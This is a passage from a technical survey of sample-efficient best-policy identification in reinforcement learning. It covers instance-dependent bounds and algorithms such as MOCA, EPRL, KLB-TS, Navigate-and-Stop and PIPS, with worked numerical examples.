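For small enough ε, down to $2^{-S}$, a low-regret learner needs at least on the order of $S\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ episodes here. A learner that explores deliberately needs only polynomially many episodes in S, and this number does not grow as ε shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 2^{-S}$ the difference is exponential in S. Optimistic identification algorithms such as ORLC and BPI-UCBVI also have low regret, so the same lower bound applies to them.

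### Gap-visitation complexity

Wagenmaker and colleagues measure the difficulty of an MDP by how quickly the best exploration policy could collect the necessary data. Let $W_h(s)$ be the highest probability with which any policy reaches state s at step h. Let $g_h(s,a)$ be the action gap, except that a unique optimal action takes the gap of the second-best action. If several actions tie for best, their gaps are zero. The gap-visitation complexity is

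$$\mathcal C(\varepsilon) = \sum_{h=1}^H \inf_\pi \max_{s,a} \min\left\{\frac{1}{d_h^\pi(s,a)\,g_h(s,a)^2},\; \frac{W_h(s)^2}{d_h^\pi(s,a)\,\varepsilon^2}\right\} + \frac{H^2\,|\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the occupancy probability and OPT(ε) contains every combination of state, action and step with $W_h(s)\,g_h(s,a) \le 3\varepsilon$.

The first fraction is the number of episodes needed to detect a gap, since detecting a gap g takes about 1/g² tries and each try takes $1/d_h^\pi(s,a)$ episodes on average. The second fraction caps this number. If no policy reaches a state with probability above W, an error of ε/W there reduces the expected return by at most ε, so the learner can ignore gaps smaller than ε/W. The last term covers a final round of sampling on actions that are still too close to separate.

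Suppose no policy in an MDP with H = 2 reaches a certain state with probability above 0.01. The state has two actions whose values differ by 0.1. Detecting this gap takes about 100 tries of each action, or 10,000 episodes per action. The table shows what this state adds to the complexity.

| ε | Detecting the gap | Final round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 80,000 | 80,200 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 8 million | about 8 million |
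| 0.0003 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The total drops at the smallest ε because the learner separates the two actions and has nothing left to do in the final round. A 0.0003-optimal policy is also 0.001-optimal, so a user who needs only 0.001 gets a better bound here by asking for 0.0003.

If a detour always led to the same state, as in the first example, detecting the gap would take 200 episodes instead of 20,000. The complexity depends on the best exploration policy, however little reward that policy earns.

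$\mathcal C(\varepsilon)$ is at most $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, and for bandits it reduces to the known optimal sum over actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that for exact identification no algorithm can improve on it in general by more than factors of H. They seek a bound for ordinary values of δ rather than the optimal constant as δ tends to zero, which the next section covers.

### How MOCA explores

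MOCA (Monte Carlo Action Elimination) is their algorithm for reaching this complexity. It treats every state at every step as a separate bandit and works backwards from the last step:

1. It estimates the highest probability of reaching each state and drops states for which this is below about $\varepsilon/(2H^2S)$, since they hardly affect any policy's value.
2. At step h, it plays policies that reach the remaining states and tries each action still under consideration. It then follows the actions it has already chosen for later steps and records the total reward.
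3. It discards actions whose average return is clearly below the best in the same state, then repeats the comparison with a finer tolerance.
4. It keeps one of the surviving actions in each state and moves to step h − 1.

Because the later policy is fixed, the average return in step 2 is an unbiased estimate of the action's value under that policy, and the learner needs no model of the transitions. However, the later policy may be slightly suboptimal, so the learner might choose an action that suits that policy but not the optimal one. Wagenmaker and colleagues control this with the inequality

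$$V_1^\star(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^H \sup_\pi \sum_s d_h^\pi(s)\,\epsilon_h(s),$$

where $\epsilon_h(s)$ is the loss from the choice in state s, given the policy for later steps. Errors therefore add up across steps, weighted by how often a policy can reach the states where they occur.

This weighting also reduces the number of episodes needed for rare states. With A actions and an error of ε/W, a bandit algorithm needs about $AW^2/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Each try takes 1/W episodes to reach the state, so the total is $AW/\varepsilon^2$, which decreases as W does.

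MOCA uses a low-regret algorithm called EULER to find policies that reach the state-action pairs that need more data. It gives EULER an artificial reward of 1 for those pairs and 0 elsewhere. When a pair has enough visits, MOCA removes its reward and restarts EULER. Low regret is useful here because the artificial reward measures progress in exploration. MOCA also groups pairs that a single policy can reach with similar probability, since exploring each state separately would make the bound grow as $S^3$.

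The whole procedure starts with a coarse tolerance and halves it each time. If only one action survives in every relevant state, MOCA stops early and returns the optimal policy. Otherwise it ends with the final round at the user's ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an ε-optimal policy after at most about

$$H^2\,\mathcal C(\varepsilon)\log\frac1\delta + \frac{C_{\mathrm{LOT}}}{\varepsilon}$$

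episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the first term is $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$, which is H² times the lower bound.

The second term accounts for the episodes needed to learn how to explore. $C_{\mathrm{LOT}}$ is polynomial in S, A, H and log(1/δ), but can be very large. For the easiest group of states, the exploration routine needs on the order of $S^3A^2H^4\log^3(1/\delta)$ episodes. In the second example with S = 40 and δ = 0.05, this is about 46 billion episodes, ignoring constants. The lower bound for low-regret learners exceeds this only when ε is below about $3\times10^{-9}$. The theorem proves an exponential separation as S grows, but it does not show that MOCA needs fewer episodes than low-regret learners at ordinary values of ε.

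### Deterministic transitions

The negative result relies on the safe action leading to $s_2$ only rarely. With deterministic transitions, a policy reaches a given state either always or never, and optimism does much better. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a bound for BPI-UCRL that depends on the MDP. For small δ and up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes is at most

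$$\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{H^4\log(1/\delta)}{p^{\min}_h(s,a)\,\max\{\tilde g_h(s,a),\varepsilon\}^2}.$$

Here $p^{\min}_h(s,a)$ is the smallest positive probability with which any deterministic policy visits $(s,a)$ at step $h$. The conditional return gap $\tilde g_h(s,a)$ is the minimum, over policies that can visit $(s,a)$ at step $h$, of the policy's largest shortfall from any state it can reach. It is never less than the ordinary action gap.

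The proof assigns each episode to the combination of state, action and step with the largest confidence bonus among those the current policy can reach. The sum of bonuses along the episode is at most H times that bonus, and this sum bounds the policy's shortfall up to a constant. Each assigned episode adds at least $p^{\min}$ expected visits to the combination, so its bonus shrinks. After about $H^4\log(1/\delta)/(p^{\min}\tilde g^2)$ assigned episodes, the bonus is too small for a policy with such a large shortfall to look optimal.

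In the first example, $p^{\min}$ for $s_2$ is $p$, so the bound contains the same $1/(p\,g_2^2)$ term as the negative result. MOCA's bound depends instead on the highest probability of reaching a state, but it uses the smaller action gaps. Either bound can be lower, depending on the MDP.

With deterministic transitions, $p^{\min}$ is 1 for every reachable state, and the conditional return gap simplifies to the difference between the optimal return and the best return of any policy that takes action a in state s at step h. *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann, 2022) introduced this quantity as the deterministic return gap.

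Suppose a first action lowers the best achievable return by 0.5 and leads to a state where two actions differ in value by 0.01. Telling those two actions apart takes about 10,000 tries of each. Both have a return gap of at least 0.5, so about four tries of each are enough to show that no optimal policy visits that state. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that MOCA would still try to learn the better action there.

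For rewards with Gaussian noise of variance σ², Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm must visit each reachable combination at least

$$\frac{\sigma^2\log(1/(4\delta))}{4\max\{\bar g_h(s,a),\,\bar g_h^{\min},\,\varepsilon\}^2}$$

times on average, where $\bar g$ is the return gap. If only one state-action pair at step h lies on an ε-optimal path, $\bar g_h^{\min}$ is the smallest positive return gap at that step. Otherwise it is zero.

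The minimum number of episodes also depends on which state-action pairs a single episode can visit. Suppose two first actions lead to different states, each with two actions, and all six state-action pairs need 100 visits. Each episode visits only one of the four second-step pairs, so the learner needs 400 episodes, which also cover the first step. In general, finding the smallest number of episodes that meets every requirement is a minimum-flow problem, a standard network problem. This number lies between the largest total of required visits at a single step and the sum of required visits over all steps.

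The algorithm EPRL (Elimination-based PAC RL) discards an action at a given state and step if no remaining policy that uses it could plausibly match the return that some policy is sure to achieve. It stops when the returns of all remaining policies are known to within ε, or when no state has more than one action left. It alternates between two rules for gathering data. Maximum-coverage sampling plays the path through the most combinations of state, action and step that still need visits, even if that path uses discarded actions. Maximum-diameter sampling plays the remaining path whose return is most uncertain.

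If there are at least two disjoint optimal paths, EPRL comes within a factor of order H² of the lower bound as δ becomes small, up to logarithms. BPI-UCRL comes within a factor of order H³ without discarding any actions, if it uses bonuses designed for deterministic transitions.

The comparison changes if there is a single optimal path and ε is much smaller than the gaps. BPI-UCRL keeps sampling until its bounds on the value are within ε of each other, while EPRL can stop once it has ruled out every alternative. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this on ten random MDPs with two states, two actions and three steps. For large ε, BPI-UCRL needed fewer episodes, by at most a factor of two or three depending on EPRL's sampling rule. For small ε, EPRL needed several orders of magnitude fewer. Maximum-diameter sampling alone often beat the maximum-coverage rule, although only the maximum-coverage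 rule has the near-optimal guarantee.

### Low regret without knowledge

*Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* also proves its earlier point that average regret can fall below εδ well before a learner can certify that its policy is good. Here, unlike in the examples above, better exploration does not solve the problem.

The MDP is a binary tree in which every action before the last step has mean reward zero. Every sequence of actions leads to the same final state, where one action has mean reward ε and the other has mean reward zero. Every earlier choice is optimal, so minimising regret only requires finding the better of the two final actions. An optimistic learner's average regret falls below εδ after on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ episodes, times terms logarithmic in S, A and H.

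As in the lower bound with one hidden action, an identification algorithm must still check that no earlier action gives an undiscovered reward larger than ε. This takes at least $SA\log(1/(4\delta))/(16\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. With a million states, 100 actions, 21 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the average regret is low enough after at most 3.9 million episodes, while identification takes at least a billion.

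Wagenmaker and colleagues left open whether MOCA's final-round term $|\mathrm{OPT}(\varepsilon)|/\varepsilon^2$ is avoidable. The result also shows that no algorithm can remove the term in general, because every near-optimal action on this tree requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits.

### Planning coverage across all steps

MOCA learns how to explore each step separately, although a single episode passes through all of them. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, treat data collection as a task of its own. The user sets a target $c_h(s,a)$ for the number of visits to each state-action pair at each step, and the learner tries to meet all targets in as few episodes as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ it must succeed, and this takes on average at least (1 − δ)φ* episodes, where

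$$\varphi^\star = \inf_\pi \max_{h,s,a} \frac{c_h(s,a)}{d_h^\pi(s,a)}$$

and the maximum covers pairs with positive targets. This bound holds even for a learner that knows the transition probabilities.

In the first example with p = 0.01, suppose all six state-action pairs need 100 visits. Choosing the safe action and the detour about equally often meets every target in about 400 episodes on average. Planning for each step separately gives 200 episodes for the first step and 400 for the second, or 600 in total. Over H steps, separate planning can overestimate the requirement by a factor of up to H. Al-Marjani and colleagues show that the gap-visitation complexity can overestimate it in the same way.

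The CovGame algorithm sets up a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary puts weights on state-action pairs that haven't met their targets, and the learner runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with those weights as rewards. After each episode, the adversary moves weight away from the pairs the learner visited, so the learner has to keep turning to pairs it has neglected. CovGame needs close to φ* episodes, plus a lower-order term for learning the transitions.

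CovGame can also serve as a component of other algorithms. For reward-free exploration, it can beat the minimax rate on MDPs that are easy to explore, even though the resulting data must work for every reward. For best-policy identification, Al-Marjani and colleagues run it repeatedly to estimate the values of all policies, while narrowing the search to those with high returns by adding constraints to the set of possible occupancy measures. This way, the algorithm never has to list policies one by one. PEDEL, an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs described in a later section, does have to list them.

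### Estimating differences between policies

Choosing between two policies doesn't require an accurate estimate of either value. The machine's optimal policy and the policy that repairs only at step 1 differ in value only because of what follows a failed first repair, so everything else cancels in the subtraction.

A learner can rely on such differences alone in contextual bandits, which have one step and a randomly drawn state. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) prove that this is not possible in tabular MDPs with several steps. A natural explanation is that a policy in a bandit doesn't influence which state it faces, while in an MDP the importance of a disagreement between policies depends on how often earlier actions lead to it.

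The additional requirement is small. Once the learner has estimated the behaviour of one reference policy, it only needs to estimate how each other policy deviates from it. Narang and colleagues build an algorithm on this principle and report the tightest bound known at the time for tabular reinforcement learning. Previous methods estimated each policy's behaviour separately.

### A fixed number of episodes

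Every algorithm so far in this section needs the user to supply ε and δ. *Instance-Dependent Fixed-Budget Pure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Jun, 2026) studies the fixed-budget setting, where the user supplies only a budget of B episodes.

BREA (Backward Reachability Estimation and Action elimination) follows the structure of MOCA. It works backwards through the steps and uses half of the budget at each step to learn how to reach states and the other half to compare actions. MOCA discards an action when a confidence interval rules it out, but the interval's width depends on δ, which BREA isn't given. BREA instead ranks the estimated gaps across a group of states that are about equally hard to reach and discards the action with the largest gap. It then divides more samples among the remaining actions and repeats until each state has one action left.

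Up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, the probability that the output has a shortfall above ε is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon B}{\mathrm{poly}(S,A,H)}\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{B}{H^5\,\max_h \kappa_h^2 \sum_s \frac{1}{W_h(s)}\sum_a \max\{g_h(s,a),\,\varepsilon/W_h(s)\}^{-2}}\right).$$

The factor $\kappa_h$ describes how much control the learner has over which states it visits at step $h$. It equals 1 if, for each reachable state, some policy reaches it with certainty, and $S$ if all $S$ states are reachable but the choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of visiting them.

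This bound holds for all ε above a threshold that depends on B, so a single run gives a guarantee for each such ε. Doubling the budget roughly squares each term, so the failure probability falls quickly once it is small.

The threshold is high for small budgets. It equals $2SH^2$ times a factor that shrinks roughly as $B^{-0.63}$. With S = 10 and H = 10, $2SH^2$ is 2,000, although no shortfall can exceed 10. The bound becomes informative only after more than a million times c episodes, where c is polynomial in S, A and H, apart from logarithmic factors.

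BREA also doesn't certify the policy it returns. Its failure bound depends on gaps and reach probabilities that the user doesn't know, so the user can't tell from the theorem whether the policy is within a given ε of optimal. Kim and colleagues accept this in exchange for control over the budget, and note that mission-critical applications may still need a verified ε. A variant of BREA takes ε as an input and uses half of its budget for a final comparison of the surviving actions. Its sample complexity closely resembles MOCA's, including the term for near-optimal actions, although the two algorithms eliminate actions by different rules.

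## Exact identification as a sequential hypothesis test

MOCA's guarantee weakens when the user wants near certainty. Al Marjani, Garivier and Proutiere (2021), in *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes*, note that its lower-order term grows as $\log^3(1/\delta)$, so it exceeds the main term when δ is very small. Other research sets ε = 0, lets δ tend to zero, and looks for the number of samples a given MDP requires as an exact multiple of log(1/δ).

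With ε = 0, identification becomes a hypothesis test. The learner must collect data until it can reject every MDP in which its recommended policy is not optimal. The test is sequential because the learner uses the data so far to decide what to sample next and when to stop.

### The information lower bound

Let M be the true MDP, with a unique optimal policy π*, and let Alt(M) be the set of alternatives, the MDPs in which π* is not optimal. Consider any learner that returns a wrong policy with probability at most δ on every MDP. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* bounds its sample complexity with an argument that Garivier and Kaufmann developed for bandits in 2016. For episodes, it runs as follows:

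1. Pick an alternative M′. The learner recommends π* with probability at least 1 − δ on M, but at most δ on M′.
2. Only the data can produce this difference. Let $\mathrm{KL}_{s,a,h}(M,M')$ be the divergence between the two MDPs' distributions of reward and next state after action a in state s at step h. Each visit adds this much, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio between M and M′.
3. The probabilities of an event under two distributions cannot differ by more than the divergence between the distributions allows. For the event that the learner recommends π*, this gives
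$$\sum_{s,a,h} \mathbb{E}_M[n_h(s,a)]\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a,h}(M,M') \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta},$$
where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits before stopping.
4. The expected number of visits is $\mathbb{E}_M[\tau]$ times an average of occupancy measures, and such an average is itself the occupancy measure w of some policy.

The inequality must hold for every alternative, including the one that the data expose least. The learner can at best choose w to make this smallest sum as large as possible. Therefore

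$$\mathbb{E}_M[\tau] \ge \frac{1}{\Gamma}\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}, \qquad \Gamma = \sup_{w}\;\inf_{M' \in \mathrm{Alt}(M)} \sum_{s,a,h} w_h(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a,h}(M,M').$$

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) describes Γ as the value of a zero-sum game. One player chooses an exploration policy to gather the most information per episode, and the adversary chooses the alternative against which that policy gathers the least. The characteristic time of the MDP is 1/Γ.

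### Two worked examples

For example, suppose a bandit has two actions whose rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and whose means differ by 0.2. The divergence between two such Gaussians is half the squared difference of their means. If the learner plays the better action a fraction w of the time, the smallest average divergence per sample with which the adversary can make the two means equal is $w(1-w)\times 0.2^2/2$. This is largest at w = 1/2, where the adversary moves each mean by 0.1 and every sample contributes 0.1²/2. Hence Γ = 0.005, and at δ = 0.01 the learner needs at least 200 × 3.73, or about 750, samples on average. With a 90–10 split, it would need at least 2,070.

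A learner that knew the gap was 0.2, but not which action was better, could take a fixed 541 samples and recommend the action with the higher average. The lower bound exceeds 541 because the learner must also be reliable on problems with smaller gaps, and it doesn't know which problem it faces.

In an MDP, the learner also has to reach the states where it needs data. In the machine example, suppose the learner knows everything except the success probabilities of a repair at step 1 and at step 2, both of which are 0.8. Running a worn machine would be better if a repair succeeded with probability below 2/3 at step 2, or below about 0.36 at step 1. A repair at step 2 contributes 0.044 towards ruling out a success probability below 2/3 there, and a repair at step 1 contributes 0.41 towards ruling out one below about 0.36.

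The best exploration policy therefore repairs at step 1 in only about 10% of episodes and otherwise runs the machine, to get data on repairs at step 2. This gives Γ ≈ 0.040, so the learner needs at least 93 episodes at δ = 0.01. A learner that always played the optimal policy would need at least 427, because that policy rarely needs a second repair.

### Sampling with a generative model

For bandits, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm turns the lower bound into a sampling rule. It computes the best allocation for the estimated problem, samples the action furthest below its target number of samples, and stops when the data rule out the alternatives. Computing the best allocation is difficult in an MDP, even with a generative model, because the lower bound's minimisation over alternative MDPs is not convex.

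An example adapted from *Adaptive Sampling* has a discount factor of 0.9 and one state in which the learner chooses between two actions. "Stay" gives reward $r_2$ and keeps the learner in that state, so always choosing it has value $10r_2$. "Gamble" gives reward $r_1$, then keeps the learner there with probability $p_1$ and otherwise moves it permanently to a state with no reward. Always choosing "gamble" therefore has value $r_1/(1-0.9p_1)$.

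| MDP | $r_2$ | $r_1$ | $p_1$ | Stay | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Average of A and B | 0.175 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 1.69 |

Gambling is optimal in both A and B but not in their average. If staying is optimal in the true MDP, then A and B are alternatives but their average is not, so a numerical search for the closest alternative can get stuck at one that is only locally closest.

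KLB-TS (KL-Ball Track-and-Stop), the algorithm in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, replaces the characteristic time with an upper bound U that has an explicit formula. The derivation uses the fact that if π* is not optimal in an alternative, changing its action in a single state already improves it there. It is therefore enough to consider one group of alternatives for each suboptimal pair (s, a). To enter that group, an alternative must change rewards and transitions by enough to overcome the action gap g(s, a). Up to constants and a lower-order term, the resulting cost is

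$$H_{sa} \approx \frac{1 + \mathrm{Var}_{s,a}(V^\star)}{g(s,a)^2},$$

where the variance is that of the next state's value. The alternative can also change what happens under optimal actions, and the cost of ruling this out is at most of order $H^\star \approx S/(g_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, with $g_{\min}$ the smallest gap. The bound is $U = 2(H^\star + \sum H_{sa})$. Suboptimal pairs receive samples in proportion to $H_{sa}$, while all optimal pairs receive equal shares. Even in the worst case, U is of order $SA/(g_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^3)$, the minimax rate with the smallest gap in place of ε.

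KLB-TS recomputes this allocation after every sample and gives each pair a minimum share, so that a bad early estimate cannot permanently exclude a pair. As δ tends to zero, the algorithm's expected number of samples is at most about $4U\log(1/\delta)$.

The experiments compared KLB-TS with BESPOKE, an earlier algorithm for ε-optimal policies, which also received the smallest gap as an input. BESPOKE starts with a long uniform sampling phase. On an MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.5, that phase takes 4.7 million samples for each state-action pair at δ = 0.05. It accounted for over 99% of BESPOKE's samples, and KLB-TS stopped much sooner. But the number of samples KLB-TS used exceeded its asymptotic bound at moderate δ and met it only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴.

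### One continuing trajectory

Without a simulator or resets, the learner can't choose its next state. Over a long run, it must enter each state as often as it leaves it, so its sampling proportions ω must satisfy

$$\sum_a \omega_{sa} = \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\,\omega_{s'a'} \qquad \text{for every state } s.$$

Al Marjani and colleagues show that the lower bound keeps its form, but the learner can now choose only proportions that meet these constraints. They again replace the non-convex characteristic time with the upper bound from KLB-TS. This bound is convex in ω and the constraints are linear, so standard methods can find the feasible proportions ω* that minimize it. The learner attains these proportions in the long run by playing action a in state s with probability $\omega^\star_{sa}/\sum_b\omega^\star_{sb}$.

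Their algorithm, Navigate-and-Stop, estimates ω* from the data and plays the average of all the policies it has computed so far. With probability $\varepsilon_t$ at time t, it instead chooses an action uniformly at random, because a wrong estimate could otherwise keep the algorithm from collecting the data needed to correct that estimate.

The exploration probability $\varepsilon_t$ may have to shrink very slowly. Consider a chain of S states where moving right advances one state and moving left returns the learner to the start. If a poor early estimate makes the learner prefer the left end, it reaches the right end only by making S − 1 random right moves in a row, which has probability of order $\varepsilon_t^{S-1}$. If $\varepsilon_t = t^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1/(S − 1), these probabilities have a finite sum, and with positive probability the learner visits the right end only finitely many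 times.

The main theorem therefore uses $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/(2(m+1))}$, where $m$ is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For a five-state chain, $m = 4$, so a quarter of the actions are still random after a million steps. If every policy keeps visiting all states, $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$ is enough for consistent estimates, and one action in a thousand is random at that point.

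The stopping rule is a generalised likelihood-ratio test. It compares how well the estimated MDP explains the data with how well any MDP can in which the estimated policy is not optimal. The logarithm of this ratio is

$$\inf_{M' \in \mathrm{Alt}(\hat M)} \sum_{s,a} N_{sa}\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(\hat M, M'),$$

where $\hat M$ is the estimated MDP and $N_{sa}$ counts visits. This is the sum from the lower bound, with estimates in place of the truth. In the two-action example, with equal sampling and an estimated gap of 0.2, the ratio grows by 0.005 per sample and reaches log(1/δ) = 4.6 after 921 samples. A valid threshold must be somewhat higher, because the learner checks it after every sample.

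Since the infimum is hard to compute in an MDP, Navigate-and-Stop uses the convex bound to get a value that never exceeds it. This can delay stopping but does not raise the error probability. As δ tends to zero, the expected stopping time is at most $2U_o\log(1/\delta)$, where $U_o$ is the value of the convex problem. Al Marjani and colleagues point out that $U_o$ can be pessimistic because it combines the smallest action gap with the rarest state, even if that gap occurs in a different state. If the learner could solve the original problem exactly, the same method's expected stopping time would be within a factor of two of the lower bound.

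Such limits give little information about how many samples are needed at a particular δ. A learner that always took a billion samples plus $\log(1/\delta)/\Gamma$ would be asymptotically optimal, but at δ = 0.01 the billion would make up almost all of its samples. *Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lazzaro, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) proves the first finite-sample bound for Navigate-and-Stop when rewards are deterministic. The bound depends on the characteristic time, how well connected the MDP is, and the curvature of the optimal characteristic time.

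### Sampling a challenger

Kone and Jamieson avoid both the non-convex problem and the loss from its relaxation. Their algorithm, PIPS (Policy Identification via Posterior Sampling), applies to episodic MDPs and finds alternatives by random sampling. It maintains a posterior distribution over MDPs, made up of a Gaussian for each mean reward and a Dirichlet distribution for each set of transition probabilities. Each episode proceeds as follows:

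1. The learner computes the policy π̂ that is optimal in the estimated MDP.
2. It draws MDPs from a widened version of the posterior until π̂ is not optimal in one of them. This MDP is the challenger.
3. It gives each state, action and step an artificial reward equal to the divergence between the estimated MDP and the challenger there. For a mean reward of $\hat\mu$ in the estimate and θ in the challenger, the reward part of the divergence is $(\hat\mu-\theta)^2/2$.
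4. It plays its exploration policy, then uses these artificial rewards to shift the policy towards actions that lead to informative places.

Repeating these steps approximates the game that defines Γ. The posterior tends to supply alternatives that the data have not yet excluded, and the exploration policy adapts to exclude them. In a small and shrinking share of episodes, the learner instead tries to reach a random combination of state, action and step, so that it doesn't neglect any combination.

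The posterior has to be wider than usual because an ordinary posterior rarely produces challengers once evidence has accumulated. In the two-action example, after 400 samples of each action, about one ordinary posterior draw in 430 reverses their order. Giving each sample a tenth of its usual weight widens the posterior enough that about one draw in five reverses it.

Drawing one candidate and checking π̂ in it takes on the order of $S^2AH$ operations. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, $S^2AH$ is 4,000, while methods such as PEDEL would have to list 10⁶⁰ policies. Kone and Jamieson give $S^2AH$ as the operation count for a whole episode, although one episode can require several candidates.

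The learner stops when a prescribed number of draws in a row all have π̂ as their optimal policy. With this rule, Kone and Jamieson prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{1}{\Gamma}\log\frac1\delta + o\!\left(\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

which matches the lower bound including its constant. They also show that the posterior probability of π* not being optimal cannot shrink faster than about $e^{-\Gamma t}$ after t episodes under any algorithm, and that PIPS achieves this rate.

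The error guarantee is also asymptotic. The ratio of the error probability to δ is at most 1 in the limit as δ tends to zero, so setting δ = 0.05 doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. The sample bound also doesn't show how the remainder depends on S, A and H.

Kone and Jamieson compared PIPS with BPI-UCBVI and two other algorithms that explore by random sampling, PSRL and SSR. They used three environments and at least 50 runs in each:

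- A version of Wagenmaker and colleagues' example in which actions with low reward lead to the informative states.
- RiverSwim, a chain of eight states with a horizon of 10, where the learner must keep going right to reach the high reward.
- A combination lock with ten states and three actions, where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start and even a correct one does so 1% of the time. A learner acting at random opens it in fewer than one episode in 10,000.

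PIPS had its largest advantage in the first environment, where low regret slows identification. Kone and Jamieson ran every algorithm without a stopping rule and recorded how often its current policy was optimal. The experiments therefore support the exploration method but don't show how many episodes PIPS needs to certify its answer.

### Ties and tolerances above zero

KLB-TS, Navigate-and-Stop and PIPS all assume a unique optimal policy. For two Gaussian actions with variance 1, the characteristic time is 8 divided by the squared gap. Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the minimum number of samples at δ = 0.01 from about 750 to about 75,000, and this minimum grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. The learner then uses most of its samples to make a distinction that hardly affects the user's reward.

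A positive ε would avoid this waste, but it makes the test harder to design. Several policies can be ε-optimal in the same MDP, so the hypotheses "this policy is ε-optimal" overlap, and the learner has to decide which correct answer to pursue. Al Marjani and colleagues note that overlapping hypotheses are already difficult in bandits and leave positive ε to future work. Kone and Jamieson describe a modified PIPS for positive ε but say its guarantees are suboptimal. It is an open question whether an algorithm can be both computationally efficient and asymptotically optimal for ε > 0.

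### Finding any policy above a threshold

A user with a fixed performance target doesn't need to know how far a policy is from optimal. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Pure Exploration for a Good Policy in Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Feedback*, study a learner that must return a policy with value at least μ₀ or report that none exists. Their example is a new treatment protocol that must match the current standard of care. On the machine with μ₀ = 1, the always-run policy is acceptable even though its shortfall is 0.576.

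Because $V^\star$ is unknown, the user cannot solve this problem by running an ε-optimal algorithm with ε set to the margin $V^\star - \mu_0$. Li and Cheung's algorithm, BEE-GPI, instead explores optimistically, as BPI-UCRL does, until it finds a policy that clears the threshold at a low level of confidence. It then tests this candidate in fresh episodes and outputs it if a lower confidence bound on its average return reaches μ₀. If the test fails, it resumes exploration with a larger budget.

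When a good policy exists, the expected number of episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2\log(1/\delta)}{(V^\star-\mu_0)^2} + \frac{H^4S^2A}{(V^\star-\mu_0)^2},$$

with further logarithms in the second term. The term with log(1/δ) doesn't depend on S or A, because high confidence is necessary only for the test of one policy. If no policy reaches the threshold, the learner has to rule all of them out, and the coefficient of log(1/δ) rises to about $H^4SA/(V^\star-\mu_0)^2$. Li and Cheung prove lower bounds with factors of H and HSA in place of H² and H⁴SA.

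With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and a margin of 1, and ignoring constants, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 460 episodes if a good policy exists. The second term is about 39 million episodes at any δ, once its logarithms are included. Extra confidence therefore requires few additional episodes, but finding the candidate may require many. If $V^\star$ equals μ₀ exactly, no algorithm with this guarantee has a finite expected stopping time.

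Li and Cheung tested BEE-GPI on two chains with four states, two actions and eight steps, at δ = 0.001 and five thresholds. It needed fewer episodes than BPI-UCRL at every threshold, even though they gave BPI-UCRL the true margin as its ε. A good policy existed in every test, so the experiments don't cover the case where none exists, which needs more episodes.

### Average reward on one trajectory

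For a system that runs indefinitely, the natural measure of a policy is its gain, the long-run average reward per step. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* explains why a low-regret run does not easily yield a policy with high gain. One policy can be better for the first N steps and another better in the long run, so a low-regret learner can play the first policy for a long time. Since N does not depend on the number of states S or actions A, the learner cannot use them to determine when to switch.

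Two quantities measure how long the effects of an action last. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to get from one state to another by the quickest route. The bias span B is how much more total reward the learner collects under optimal play by starting in the best state instead of the worst. For example, suppose the machine runs forever and a sound machine becomes worn with probability 0.001 each time it runs. Getting from sound to worn takes 1,000 steps on average, so D = 1,000. Starting worn instead of sound lowers total reward by about 1.25, so B ≈ 1.25.

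With a generative model, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) shows that the minimax sample complexity is $SAB\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ up to a constant factor when $B \ge 1$. On a single trajectory, *Finding good policies* proves that no online algorithm can have a sample complexity polynomial in $S$, $A$ and the bias span, so any bound must also depend on the diameter.

Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, use data from a fixed behaviour policy, and their bound grows with the rarity of the state-action pair that this policy visits least. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, lets the learner choose its actions and requires no advance knowledge of D or B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a policy whose gain is within ε of optimal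 from every state, after a number of steps of order at most

$$D\sum_{s,a}\min\{d_{sa},D\} + \frac{SA(B+1)}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{SAD}{\varepsilon},$$

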